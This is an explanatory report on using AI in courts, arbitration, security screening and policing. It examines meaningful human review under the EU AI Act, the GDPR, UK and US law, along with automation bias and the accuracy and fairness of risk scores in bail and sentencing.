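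Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, notes in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025) that court systems around the world are adopting AI and that individual judges are using it in their work. According to the summary in the International Association of Judges' *AI in judicial systems*, she considers access to a human judge and a human lawyer essential to judicial independence, and wants judges to oversee any new technology in the courts. In a UN press release carried by Scoop, *States Must Avoid Techno-Solutionism, Keep Judges In Control Of AI Use* (2025), she says that AI "should never be pursued as an end in itself".

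Courts already rely on things they do not fully understand, such as forensic science, but a lawyer can cross-examine a forensic expert and call another one. Nobody can do that with an AI summary that the parties do not know about, or with a model that the supplier has since replaced.

Requiring a person to sign off on each decision addresses the other arguments but not this one. A judge who makes every decision herself can still depend on a summary that leaves out the defence's best point. Courts that take Sharp's warning seriously need control over their tools, including the right to test them, keep a version fixed and stop using one, whether the tools make decisions or only assist with them.

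### The case for letting machines decide

Defenders of machine decisions can object that these arguments compare AI with an ideal judge. Real judges disagree with one another a great deal, so a defendant's sentence can depend on which judge hears the case, and having a human judge may then be little comfort. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared the sentences that 123 retired judges and three families of language models (GPT, Gemini and Claude) gave in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. Studies of bail have also found large differences between judges.

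Delay is an injustice too. In England and Wales, the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, had 80,203 open cases at the end of 2025, more than twice as many as in 2019. About a quarter had been open for at least a year. An open case may keep a defendant in custody or prevent a victim from moving on. Sharp herself thinks it would be irresponsible not to use AI for tasks such as listing and transcription. Supporters of AI judges would ask why the same reasoning doesn't extend to simple decisions.

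People also already accept machine decisions. Vos says that eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, each within 24 hours, and reportedly resolves 90 per cent of them without human intervention. He expects litigants to trust machine decisions once they prove at least as reliable as human ones, and he warns against holding AI to a higher standard than people. *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases* (Janes, 2026) reports that another English judge, Joanna Smith of the High Court, says there is "definitely scope" for AI to decide traffic or parking disputes.

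*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found signs that language models have real conceptual competence in judging whether someone has broken a rule, and concluded that such judgements need not be worse without "a human touch". This is evidence against the old assumption that machines cannot recognise when an unusual fact matters.

This argument is serious, and it is strongest for small disputes that now wait months or never reach a court. Its weakest point is the inference that more consistent rulings are better ones. If every court used the same harsh model, it would affect all defendants, not only those who come before one harsh judge. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes an experiment with sexual assault cases in which models were more consistent than human jurors and less likely to convict, but showed the same psychological biases. Models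 can also be inconsistent. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing the format of a question about a legal text could lead a model to a wildly different conclusion.

The argument from delay also omits the option of paying for more judges and courtrooms. Sharp cites a House of Lords committee's finding that government funding for the courts service was 21 per cent lower in real terms in 2019–20 than in 2010–11. She does not want AI to replace public investment. But money that never arrives does not help people whose cases are waiting now, so a court that refuses to use AI should be able to explain how else it will hear their cases in reasonable time.

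The eBay figures show that people will put up with automated decisions about purchases, but they show very little about whether people would accept such decisions about prison or child custody.

### Consent, and the judge with a thousand drafts

Vos tries to accommodate both sides with the principle that machines should make no judicial decisions without the fully informed consent of the parties. He uses language models every day and thinks lawyers and judges have no choice but to embrace AI. If commercial parties want a cheap answer in minutes instead of a human judgment after months or years, he sees no reason in principle to stop them. He suggests that such decisions might start with largely mechanical questions, such as damages for personal injury or the value of shares in a dispute between shareholders. He thinks legislation would be needed before machines could decide cases in the courts,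 even with the parties' consent.

The principle depends heavily on how free and informed the consent is. Vos observes that most countries have not yet built the specialised models that courts would need, or tested them for reliability and bias. Until they do, nobody can tell a litigant how often the machine is wrong, so her consent is hardly informed.

Delay can also make consent less free. Suppose a court offers a defendant in custody a machine ruling on bail today or a hearing before a judge next week. She will probably choose the machine ruling, whatever she thinks of it. Vos predicted in April that parties would first agree to machine decisions in routine cases and that acceptance would then "rapidly become automatic". That is plausible, and automatic acceptance could turn an informed choice into a formality.

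AI could take over decisions from human judges through private arbitration, in which the parties agree to let someone other than a court decide. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, promote their own system, Arbitrus, as a way to cut the cost of resolving a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. They claim that it performs as well as human arbitrators, though they are selling the product. They also expect mass private adjudication to gradually outcompete public courts. A customer who accepts an arbitration clause in a long set of terms has given much less meaningful consent than two construction firms that negotiate the same clause knowing what it means.

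Vos says the hardest problem is drawing the line between machine-made and machine-assisted decisions. Judges' legal research tools can also answer the question a judge has to decide, far faster than she can check the answer. Vos thinks a judge who receives 1,000 decisions to approve will inevitably approve them because of economic and time pressure.

Simple arithmetic supports him. A machine that takes ten seconds per case finishes 1,000 cases in under three hours. A judge who spends twenty minutes checking each one needs about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. If the court gives her two days, she has about a minute per case, the same as the imagined magistrate with sixty files and one hour, and the machine is then making the decisions.

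A rule against machine-made decisions is not enough by itself, because judges also need time to check what the machine drafts. A court could evade Vos's principle without meaning to by buying a fast drafting tool and keeping the same number of judges. To apply the principle honestly, it would have to limit the number of drafts to what its judges can check. It could also ask for the parties' consent whenever a judge lacks the time to reach her own view. Both safeguards would reduce the savings from AI, since much of the saving comes from spending less human time on each case.

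### An AI arbitrator with a human reviewer

The American Arbitration Association and its international division announced an AI arbitrator in December 2025. As Vos describes it, the service decides construction disputes between two parties on documents alone, up to a limit he gives as either $25,000 or $50,000. The parties must first agree to arbitrate, as in any arbitration. The AI then evaluates the merits and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator tests the draft's reasoning and evaluates the decision.

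This is a sensible place to start because the parties are businesses, the sums are small, and a mistake costs money that the losing side can in principle recover. There are also no witnesses, so the reviewer can see everything the AI used. A judge who reads an AI summary of a live hearing she did not attend is much less able to check it.

The losing party may also be able to challenge a machine-made award in court. Under the New York Convention, the treaty that lets courts enforce foreign arbitration awards, a court can refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with public policy. Vos thinks the possibility of such challenges may make machine-made awards less attractive.

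It is harder to tell whether the human arbitrator really decides. Suppose reading the documents and reaching a view takes ten hours, and writing the award takes two. A good AI draft could save most of the two hours, but a reviewer still needs the other ten to form her own view. If her fee covers only three hours, she can check whether the draft is coherent but not whether it omits an important invoice. A business considering the service should ask how long reviewers spend on a case, whether they read the documents before the draft, and how often they change the result. If reviewers rarely spend long enough to form their own view, the parties should know that they are consenting to a machine-made decision.

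### Clearing a bag and accusing its owner

Security checkpoints hold no hearings, but the same arguments apply to them if we consider each possible response to a scan separately. Staff can let a bag through, open it, or act against its owner by detaining her or refusing to let her board.

Letting a bag through takes nothing from its owner. She has nothing to appeal and needs no mercy, so the arguments about fair treatment don't entitle her to a human screener. If the bag holds a weapon, the risk falls on the other passengers, and a single missed bomb could kill everyone on board. They need whichever arrangement misses the fewest weapons, whether that is a person, a machine or both. The operator can find out which one does by testing with planted threats.

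Opening a bag usually delays the owner by a few minutes and takes away some privacy, but it shows whether the alarm was right, so an alarm alone can justify it. The burden becomes more serious if the system keeps flagging the same people, so the operator should also compare false alarm rates between groups.

An alarm is reason enough to open a bag, but not to detain its owner or refuse to let her fly. Those decisions treat her as a suspect, and an alarm is very weak evidence that she is one. Suppose one bag in 100,000 holds a gun, and a detector flags 90 per cent of bags with guns and 5 per cent of bags without. In a million bags, it would flag nine of the ten with guns and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 5,600 would be real.

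If an image is misleading, a second person who looks at it and agrees with the detector adds little to the case against the traveller. The officer needs new evidence, such as the contents of the bag, and should hear the traveller's explanation. The arguments for giving reasons and a hearing apply fully here, because the traveller is about to be detained or stopped from travelling and may be innocent.

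Courts can let a machine make favourable decisions and leave unfavourable ones to a judge only in some cases. A bail court could let a formula release low-risk defendants and require a judge to decide on any detention, although it would then have to monitor the harm to victims from mistaken releases. A court cannot divide decisions this way in a civil claim, because every decision for one party is a decision against the other.

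### Questions for sorting decisions

An institution can ask five questions about each decision to determine whether a person must make it. It should ask them separately for each step, since one alarm can lead to a bag search and then to an arrest.

| Question | A person should decide if | A machine may be enough if |
|---|---|---|
| How severe is the harm from a mistake? | Someone could lose her liberty, home or family | A small sum or a few minutes are at stake |
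| Can anyone reverse it? | The loss is permanent, like time in a cell | A refund or a second look puts it right |
| Did those affected consent? | They had no real choice, or did not know the error rate | They understood the risk and had a practical alternative |
| Can anyone check the answer? | The decision turns on discretion or contested values | A record, a test or an open bag settles it |
| Is there an appeal? | This is the last chance to object | A person will hear the case afresh on request |

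Severe harm to the subject of a decision is usually enough on its own to require a human decision-maker, even if she has agreed to let a machine decide and can appeal, because winning an appeal cannot give back a week already spent in jail. Where the harm is small, a good appeal can make up for weak consent. The appeal has to be cheap and quick, and the person who hears it must do more than read the machine's reasons and agree.

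The severity of a possible error cannot always determine whether a person must make the decision. In bag screening, a missed weapon could cause terrible and irreversible harm, but tests can measure how often people and machines miss weapons, and a human screener may miss more. The best protection is whichever combination of person and machine performs best. Sentencing has no such test, so the reasons for keeping a human judge are her discretion and her duty to answer for the result.

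The questions also show when a person's involvement has to be more than formal. If a court concludes that a bail decision needs a judge because the defendant could lose her job while in custody, the judge's review must be meaningful.

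## Checking what the law requires of the human reviewer

Two kinds of European law deal with the human reviewer. The EU's AI Act requires those who make and use riskier AI systems to arrange human oversight. Data protection law restricts decisions about people in which no person has played a real part. As of October 2026, only data protection law binds a court or police force on this point, because the EU has postponed the AI Act's oversight duties to December 2027. The United Kingdom has rewritten its version of the data protection rule, and the United States has no general rule of either kind.

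An institution can work out its legal obligations by asking whether the law covers its system, who must oversee the system, what that person must be able to do, and what affected people can demand.

### Is the system covered?

The AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose and bans some uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned uses, including predicting whether an individual will commit a crime and real-time biometric identification by police in public places. Both bans have applied since February 2025. The first covers only predictions based solely on personality traits or profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour). Police may still use a tool to support a human assessment that starts from verifiable facts about a crime. The second has exceptions for purposes such as finding a missing person.

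The Act classes most of the tools that matter to courts and border posts as "high-risk", meaning they are lawful but regulated. It lists these uses in *Annex III*.

| Area | High-risk uses include | Uses the list leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance by comparing them with a database | Confirming that someone is the person she claims to be |
| Policing | Assessing the risk that someone will offend or reoffend; evaluating the reliability of evidence | No stated exclusion |
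| Borders | Assessing the security risk a traveller poses; helping to examine asylum and visa applications | Verifying travel documents |
| Courts | Helping a judge to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case | Purely administrative work |

Baggage screening is not on the list. The EU regulates airport security equipment under a separate civil aviation security regulation, and the AI Act only requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for that equipment. An airport therefore has to look mainly to aviation law for its screeners' duties, even though a missed bomb would do far more harm than most errors by the systems on the list.

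The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples for courts. A system is high-risk if it drafts judgments, even for small claims, or if it analyses the facts of a case and suggests which precedents apply. A tool that searches case law by keyword or area of law is not high-risk. Neither is one that transcribes hearings, though it could become high-risk if it also summarised the transcript or selected the key arguments.

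One exemption depends on when the tool is used. A tool may compare a judge's finished draft with the file and point out facts she has not addressed, as long as it does not suggest how to resolve them. The same tool used before she starts writing would not qualify, because it would not be improving a "previously completed human activity". This fits the concern about anchoring, since a judge who has written her draft has already formed her own view.

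Risk scores are harder to classify. The list explicitly includes reoffending scores used by police. If a judge uses one, the entry for courts probably applies, because the draft guidelines mention "determining risk" alongside assessing evidence and drafting reasons as work that goes beyond clerical help. But a simple points table may not be an AI system. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. If a European court adopted a tool like the Public Safety Assessment, which uses rounded regression weights, lawyers could argue either way about whether it is an AI system.

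An institution cannot avoid the high-risk category by promising that a person will check the output. According to the European Commission, human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so it does not change the classification. For example, a court may use a tool that sorts incoming claims by type under an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks. If the tool also weighs whether a claim is admissible and recommends an answer, it loses the exemption, even if court staff review every recommendation. A supplier cannot avoid the category by splitting a system into modules that each look harmless, because the Commission would assess their combined effect.

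An Annex III system that profiles people never qualifies for an exemption. Under Article 6 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a provider that relies on an exemption must document its assessment before selling the system and must register the system. A court considering such a tool can ask to see the written assessment. The guidelines were still a draft when the consultation on them closed in June 2026, and they do not bind the courts.

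### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In July the EU adopted the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, partly because the technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The rules for Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, will apply from 2 August 2028.

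Some public bodies may have longer to comply. As adopted in 2024, the Act gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems meet its requirements, unless someone significantly changes the design before then. On that basis, a court that installs a drafting tool next year could use it for several years before Article 14 applies. The court could still write Article 14's requirements into the purchase contract now.

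There is also little official advice on what good oversight looks like. The Commission's draft guidelines cover which systems are high-risk, but not how many files a reviewer can properly check in an hour. Technical standards should fill part of the gap, since a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply with the law. But Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) noted in May that only three were out in draft, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*, though it is based on the text of June 2024.

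### Who must oversee the system, and what must they be able to do?

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, the court or police force that uses it. *Article 14*, in the Commission's consolidated text, mainly requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system in a particular case, and stop it safely.

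Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the regulator.

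These provisions cover most of what meaningful review requires. Article 14 deals with information, Article 26 with skill, and both with authority, but neither mentions time. If a court gave the imagined magistrate proper training and authority but still expected her to review sixty files an hour, her lawyer would have to argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, or that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" at that speed. Both readings are reasonable, but the court could answer that Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

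The Omnibus also weakened a related duty for providers and deployers of any AI system. They previously had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", but now they only have to take measures to support its development, which is easier to satisfy with an optional online course. Article 26 has a separate training requirement, but it covers only high-risk systems and has not yet taken effect.

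Article 14 does not generally require a human in the loop, and a human on the loop may be enough. For courts, a recital (an introductory passage that helps to interpret a law) goes further, stating that final decision-making must remain a human activity. *The AI Act* (2026), an article in *Bialystok Legal Studies*, therefore concludes that AI may support judges but should not replace them. But recitals do not create obligations by themselves, and Article 14 contains no matching rule. A litigant insisting on a human judge would do better to rely on the right to a fair trial, the national constitution or the court's own rules on AI.

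### Two people for a face match

The strictest check in Article 14 applies to remote biometric identification, such as comparing the faces of people in a station with a list of suspects. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A recital allows one of them to be the system's operator and suggests that automatically logging each verification may be enough.

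How much the second reviewer adds depends on how independently the two work. Suppose each reviewer, working alone, would wrongly confirm one false match in ten. If their errors were independent, both would confirm only one in a hundred. But both look at the same two photographs, and two people who look alike to one reviewer will often look alike to the other. If the second reviewer also sees the first one's verdict, the joint error rate could rise to nearly one in ten.

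The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Those are the main public uses of the technology, so a country could remove the check from most of the matches that lead to an arrest. A police force that wants to rely on this exception needs to point to the law that grants it, and being short of staff is not enough.

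Article 26 adds safeguards for searches of recorded footage, which the Act calls post-remote identification. To search for a particular suspect, police must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. The request goes to a judicial authority, or to an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to court review. Police do not need authorisation to first identify a potential suspect from verifiable facts linked to the offence. They may not base a decision that has an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output. "Solely" also appears in data protection law, where courts and regulators have had longer to interpret it.

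### What can the affected person demand?

Oversight rules focus on the person operating the system. Ji (2026) objects in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that sound judgement by a judge or caseworker is only part of what matters, and that the person subject to the decision also needs room to understand and question it. Data protection law comes closer to providing that room.

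Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards.

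Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an institution cannot avoid Article 22 just by having someone click "approve". The guidelines require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. If the reviewer routinely applies automated outputs without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as made by a machine.

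The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in December 2023, in case C-634/21, usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score about her. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal.

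The Court's main reason was that people would otherwise face a gap in legal protection. The bank did not know how the score was produced, so it could not explain it, and the agency could refuse to explain it because the agency had not made the decision. The same gap could arise when a court uses a supplier's risk score.

Under SCHUFA, a score counts as a decision when the people using it rely on it strongly, so not every influential score qualifies. The Court gave no percentage for strong reliance, but in the case it considered, lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The judge in Dane County departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of cases, which would make it difficult to argue that the score had already decided them. The argument would be much stronger in a court where judges detained 99 out of every 100 people with high scores.

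The Law Enforcement Directive, not the GDPR, covers criminal justice, including criminal courts, and EU countries have to write it into national law. Its Article 11 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises such decisions and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Unlike the GDPR, it has no exception for consent, which makes sense because a suspect in custody can hardly refuse freely. The Court has not settled whether SCHUFA's reasoning applies to the Directive, but the wording is so similar that a police force would be unwise to assume it does not. The Court has separately required a person to review automated matches in air passengers' booking data.

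Under Article 26 of the AI Act, deployers will have to tell people when they use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about them, although the Law Enforcement Directive's narrower disclosure rules apply to policing. Article 86 adds a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right helps a defendant even when a judge made the decision, because she does not have to show that it was "solely" automated, but neither article entitles her to a different result.

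Data protection authorities may not supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, since that could threaten judges' independence. So a litigant who thinks a formula decided her case will usually have to raise the point on appeal.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22. Under the new provisions, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Similar provisions cover the police.

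Writing the word "meaningful" into the statute makes token approval harder to defend, but the same Act relaxed the rules for decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Organisations may now generally automate significant decisions if they tell the person affected and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records and biometric data used to identify people. The UK has moved much of the protection from before the decision to after it, which helps someone refused a permit more than someone who has already been held overnight.

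The Act does not set a minimum review time or override rate. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, gave more detail in its guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the Act. It said reviewers should weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data, take other factors into account, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. An assessor can turn each of these into a question about a particular case, and should also check for new regulations, because ministers can specify situations that do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

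### What US law leaves open

Darapaneni and colleagues note that the United States has no comprehensive federal data protection statute. It also has no federal law that gives people a general right to have a human review an automated decision. The existing protection comes mostly from constitutional rules about the decision itself. The government may not take away someone's liberty or property without due process, and the procedure this requires depends on what is at stake. After an arrest without a warrant, a judicial officer must promptly decide whether there was probable cause, generally within 48 hours.

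These rules guarantee that a judicial officer takes part, but they give little guidance on how she should use a score. In *State v. Loomis*, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider risk scores, subject to warnings and limits. An American defendant who objects to an AI recommendation normally has to show that it made the procedure unfair, whereas a European defendant may need to show only a lack of human involvement.

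In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to ensure appropriate human oversight of "high-impact" AI, which affects airport and border screening but not courts. California's privacy regulator has adopted a definition of human involvement for private businesses. It requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A state court could copy this definition into its own policy, but the regulation doesn't require it to.

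### Can people do what the law expects?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some emphasise the official's discretion, and some require meaningful human input. Green argues that such policies rest on a mistake, because the evidence does not show that people can perform the oversight expected of them. People follow poor recommendations and override good ones.

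His second criticism is that oversight rules can make matters worse. An agency that wants to buy a faulty tool can answer objections by pointing to the official who will check its output. The tool then goes into use, and if it causes harm, the blame falls on a front-line officer who had little chance of catching the error. This resembles "human-washing", except that the reassurance comes from the law.

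Green would require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

One reply is that people may oversee some tools better than Green fears. The court studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review show no sign of over-reliance, and the Utah judges often departed from the recommendation. This answers the worry that judges merely sign what the formula produces. It doesn't show that departing from the recommendation improved their decisions, so the other half of Green's criticism remains unanswered.

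Johann Laux, a legal scholar, accepts that human overseers are unreliable. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argues that institutions should therefore plan for overseers to fail, as democracies do with officials, and build in checks on them. Another reply is that accuracy is not the only reason to have a judge, since someone has to answer for a prison sentence.

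That last reply works for sentencing, but it doesn't justify relying on a reviewer whose only job is to catch a machine's mistakes. A person who checks face matches and misses most of the false ones provides neither accuracy nor a considered judgement she could answer for. Green's demand for evidence seems right for that kind of review, and an institution can meet it by testing its reviewers before it relies on them. His proposal would also delay useful tools, but a tool whose safety depends on human checks isn't ready until someone knows whether the checks work.

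### Enforcing the reference to automation bias

The AI Act is unusual in naming a psychological bias. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply it in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of a possible tendency to rely on it too much (automation bias). In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier doubt that this requirement can be enforced effectively as it stands.

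One problem is that people can be aware of automation bias without resisting it. An officer can read the company's on-screen warning every morning and still follow the system too readily. Another is that the duty falls mainly on the provider, but the deployer's workload, targets and staffing also contribute to the bias, and the provider does not control how many alarms an officer has to clear in a shift.

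It is also hard to prove that a reviewer trusted the AI too much. If an officer wrongly confirms a face match, a regulator cannot tell from that one error whether she would have made the same mistake without the system. Finding out requires a comparison, such as giving similar officers the same photographs with and without the system's answer. In sentencing, where there is no agreed right answer, the comparison would show only that the system had changed the result.

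Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards should refer to the current state of research on automation bias. A regulator could then check whether a provider had used a design that research supports, without having to determine what an officer was thinking. The rest of Article 14 also allows a more direct check. If trained reviewers, working under the conditions the provider specifies, regularly approve planted errors, it is hard to argue that people can "effectively" oversee the system. If they catch the errors in the provider's tests but miss them at the station, the problem is more likely to be the deployer's training or support.

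The reference to automation bias is therefore a weak basis for a separate offence but useful as evidence. Because it warns both the provider and the deployer of the risk, neither can plausibly claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

### An officer who approves 98 per cent

Suppose police in an EU country use an AI system to recommend whether to release arrested people or hold them until they see a judge. The system estimates each person's risk of reoffending from their record and the facts of the alleged offence. If one officer receives 1,000 recommendations over three months and approves 980 of them, is she making the decisions?

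The figure alone cannot answer this, because the system may usually be right. An assessor should first separate the recommendations by direction. For example, if the system recommended release 900 times and detention 100 times, and the officer made all 20 overrides to detain people it had recommended releasing, then her approval rate for detention is 100 per cent. She released no one the system recommended detaining.

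According to the system's logs, she opened the arrest file in 30 of those 100 cases and approved the other 70 from a screen with a name, a score and a recommendation. Her approvals alone would not have shown this, because she could have examined every case and agreed. She was well trained and could overrule the system without anyone's consent, but she had about a minute for each case.

The AI Act covers this system because assessing the risk of reoffending is a high-risk use, and having a human reviewer does not change that. If the system relied on profiling alone, it could fall under the Act's ban. From December 2027, or possibly later for an older system, the police will have to comply with Article 26. They can show that the reviewer has training and authority, but it will be harder to show that a minute per case amounts to the necessary support.

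The Law Enforcement Directive already applies, and its test covers each decision separately. In the 30 cases where she read the file, the police can fairly argue that she made the decision with the machine's assistance, though they would still need to show that she considered what she read. In the other 70, she had no information on which to decide differently. Those detentions look like decisions based solely on automated processing, which are unlawful unless a national law authorises them and provides safeguards. Her 20 overrides do not help the police defend those detentions, because they concern other people.

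In the UK, the same 70 cases would probably fail the test of meaningful human involvement. The police would then have to provide the statutory safeguards, subject to exceptions for law enforcement, and meet stricter conditions if the system used sensitive data. In the United States, no general rule would make the officer's lack of involvement unlawful in itself. A detainee's lawyer would focus on whether the police had probable cause for the arrest and whether a judicial officer reviewed it in time.

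One of the 70 detainees in the EU would not know any of this from her detention order, which carries the officer's name. Her lawyer should ask for the log entry for her case, the information on the screen, and the time between when it appeared and when the officer approved. The officer's overall approval rate would be useful background, but only the record of that decision can show whether anyone considered releasing her.

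## Using risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole

Researchers have studied how judges respond to risk scores more closely than any other use of AI in court. Judges often reject the scores' recommendations, and in the first randomised trial, showing judges the score made no detectable difference to how often their bail decisions were wrong. These findings count against both the hope that scores will make judges more accurate and the fear that judges will simply obey them.

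### From a criminal record to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine factors, according to *How the PSA Works*, a guide from APPR, the initiative that helps US courts use the tool. They are the person's age; whether the current offence is violent; any pending charge; past convictions for misdemeanours, felonies and violent crimes; recent and older missed court dates; and any past sentence of incarceration.

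Software gives points for these factors and adds them up separately for three outcomes. The score for missing court uses only four facts: a pending charge, any past conviction, recent missed court dates and older ones. The score for a new arrest uses seven factors, including age, and the flag for violence uses five. Suppose a pending charge and a past conviction earn one point each and a recent missed court date earns two. Someone with all three has four points, which the software converts to a score from 1 to 6.

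The scores then go into a grid written by local officials. According to APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, the grid matches a person's scores for missing court and for a new arrest to a presumed level of release, and a table lists the conditions for each level, such as court reminders or supervision. Grids vary by place even though the scoring is uniform, so two people with identical records can receive different recommendations in different counties.

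APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* advises against putting detention in the grid and says that scores should not justify detention on their own. It also opposes automatic increases for serious charges, because they weaken the tool's basis in research. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits staff from calculating scores by hand or combining the three scores into one. It also requires each report to show the person's result on every factor, which lets the judge check them. If the report counts a court date the defendant missed because she was in hospital, her lawyer can point it out.

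Courts differ in how freely they let judges depart from the grid. In a matrix for another tool, California Courts (2024) tells judges to consider the charges, information from both lawyers and the person's circumstances, but also to limit exceptions so that they don't "overshadow the rule". Consistency is a reasonable aim, but a judge who feels she must save exceptions for rare cases has less authority than the list of relevant facts suggests.

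Tools for sentencing and parole work in much the same way. The best known is COMPAS, a commercial product whose maker discloses little about how it calculates scores. Pennsylvania's parole board has used a more complex method called a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no other advanced machine-learning system used in practice to predict crime.

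### Where to draw the line

Suppose a county releases all 1,000 people its police arrest and records which of them are arrested again before trial. These invented figures show the results by risk score.

| Score | People | Arrested again | Not arrested again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| 2 | 250 | 45 | 205 |
| 3 | 220 | 55 | 165 |
| 4 | 160 | 55 | 105 |
| 5 | 110 | 45 | 65 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

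If the county treats scores of 5 and 6 as high risk, it flags 170 people, of whom 75 are arrested again and 95 are not. It misses another 175 people who are arrested again. Lowering the threshold to 4 flags 55 of them, but also 105 more people who are not arrested again. The hit rate rises from 30 to 52 per cent, and the false alarm rate from 13 to 27 per cent.

The better threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If both kinds count equally, a threshold of 5 produces 270 errors, a threshold of 4 produces 320, and flagging nobody would produce only 250. Flagging the people who score 4 makes sense only if missing a re-arrest is nearly twice as bad as flagging someone needlessly.

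Even that comparison assumes that restricting a person prevents the new arrest. Imai and colleagues sort defendants into four groups to show why it may not. The first group would stay out of trouble with or without cash bail, and the second would offend either way. Cash bail would stop the third group from offending but lead the fourth to offend, for instance because they might lose their jobs while in jail. The county has a public-safety reason to demand cash only from the third group, and a risk score cannot identify who belongs to it.

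### How accurate the scores are

Researchers usually report a tool's accuracy as the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which does not depend on any one threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person whom police rearrested has a higher score than a randomly chosen person whom they did not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A systematic review by Desmarais and colleagues, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. The score in the invented county has an AUC of 0.67, so its table gives a fair idea of ordinary performance. The score clearly sorts people better than chance, yet more than half of those with a 5 or 6 are not arrested again. For tools used at sentencing, another review found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people.

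The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. If a tool doubled everyone's estimated risk, its AUC would stay the same. A judge also needs to know whether the tool is *calibrated*, meaning that of the people it gives a 10 per cent risk, about 10 per cent reoffend. Few validation studies report this, so a court should ask for local figures on outcomes at each score.

Accuracy can also differ between racial groups, depending on what one compares. Desmarais and colleagues found broadly similar accuracy across groups in 11 studies, although three studies found lower accuracy for defendants of colour. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) cites an investigation that found COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate for white defendants.

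Both findings can be true. Suppose police re-arrest 40 of 100 people in one group and 20 of 100 in another. A tool flags 40 people in the first group and 20 in the second, and in each group half of those flagged are re-arrested, so a flag is equally reliable in both. But the tool wrongly flags 20 of the 60 people in the first group who are not re-arrested, or 33 per cent, compared with 10 of 80 in the second, or about 13 per cent. When groups have different re-arrest rates, no imperfect tool can equalise every such measure, so a court has to decide which one matters most.

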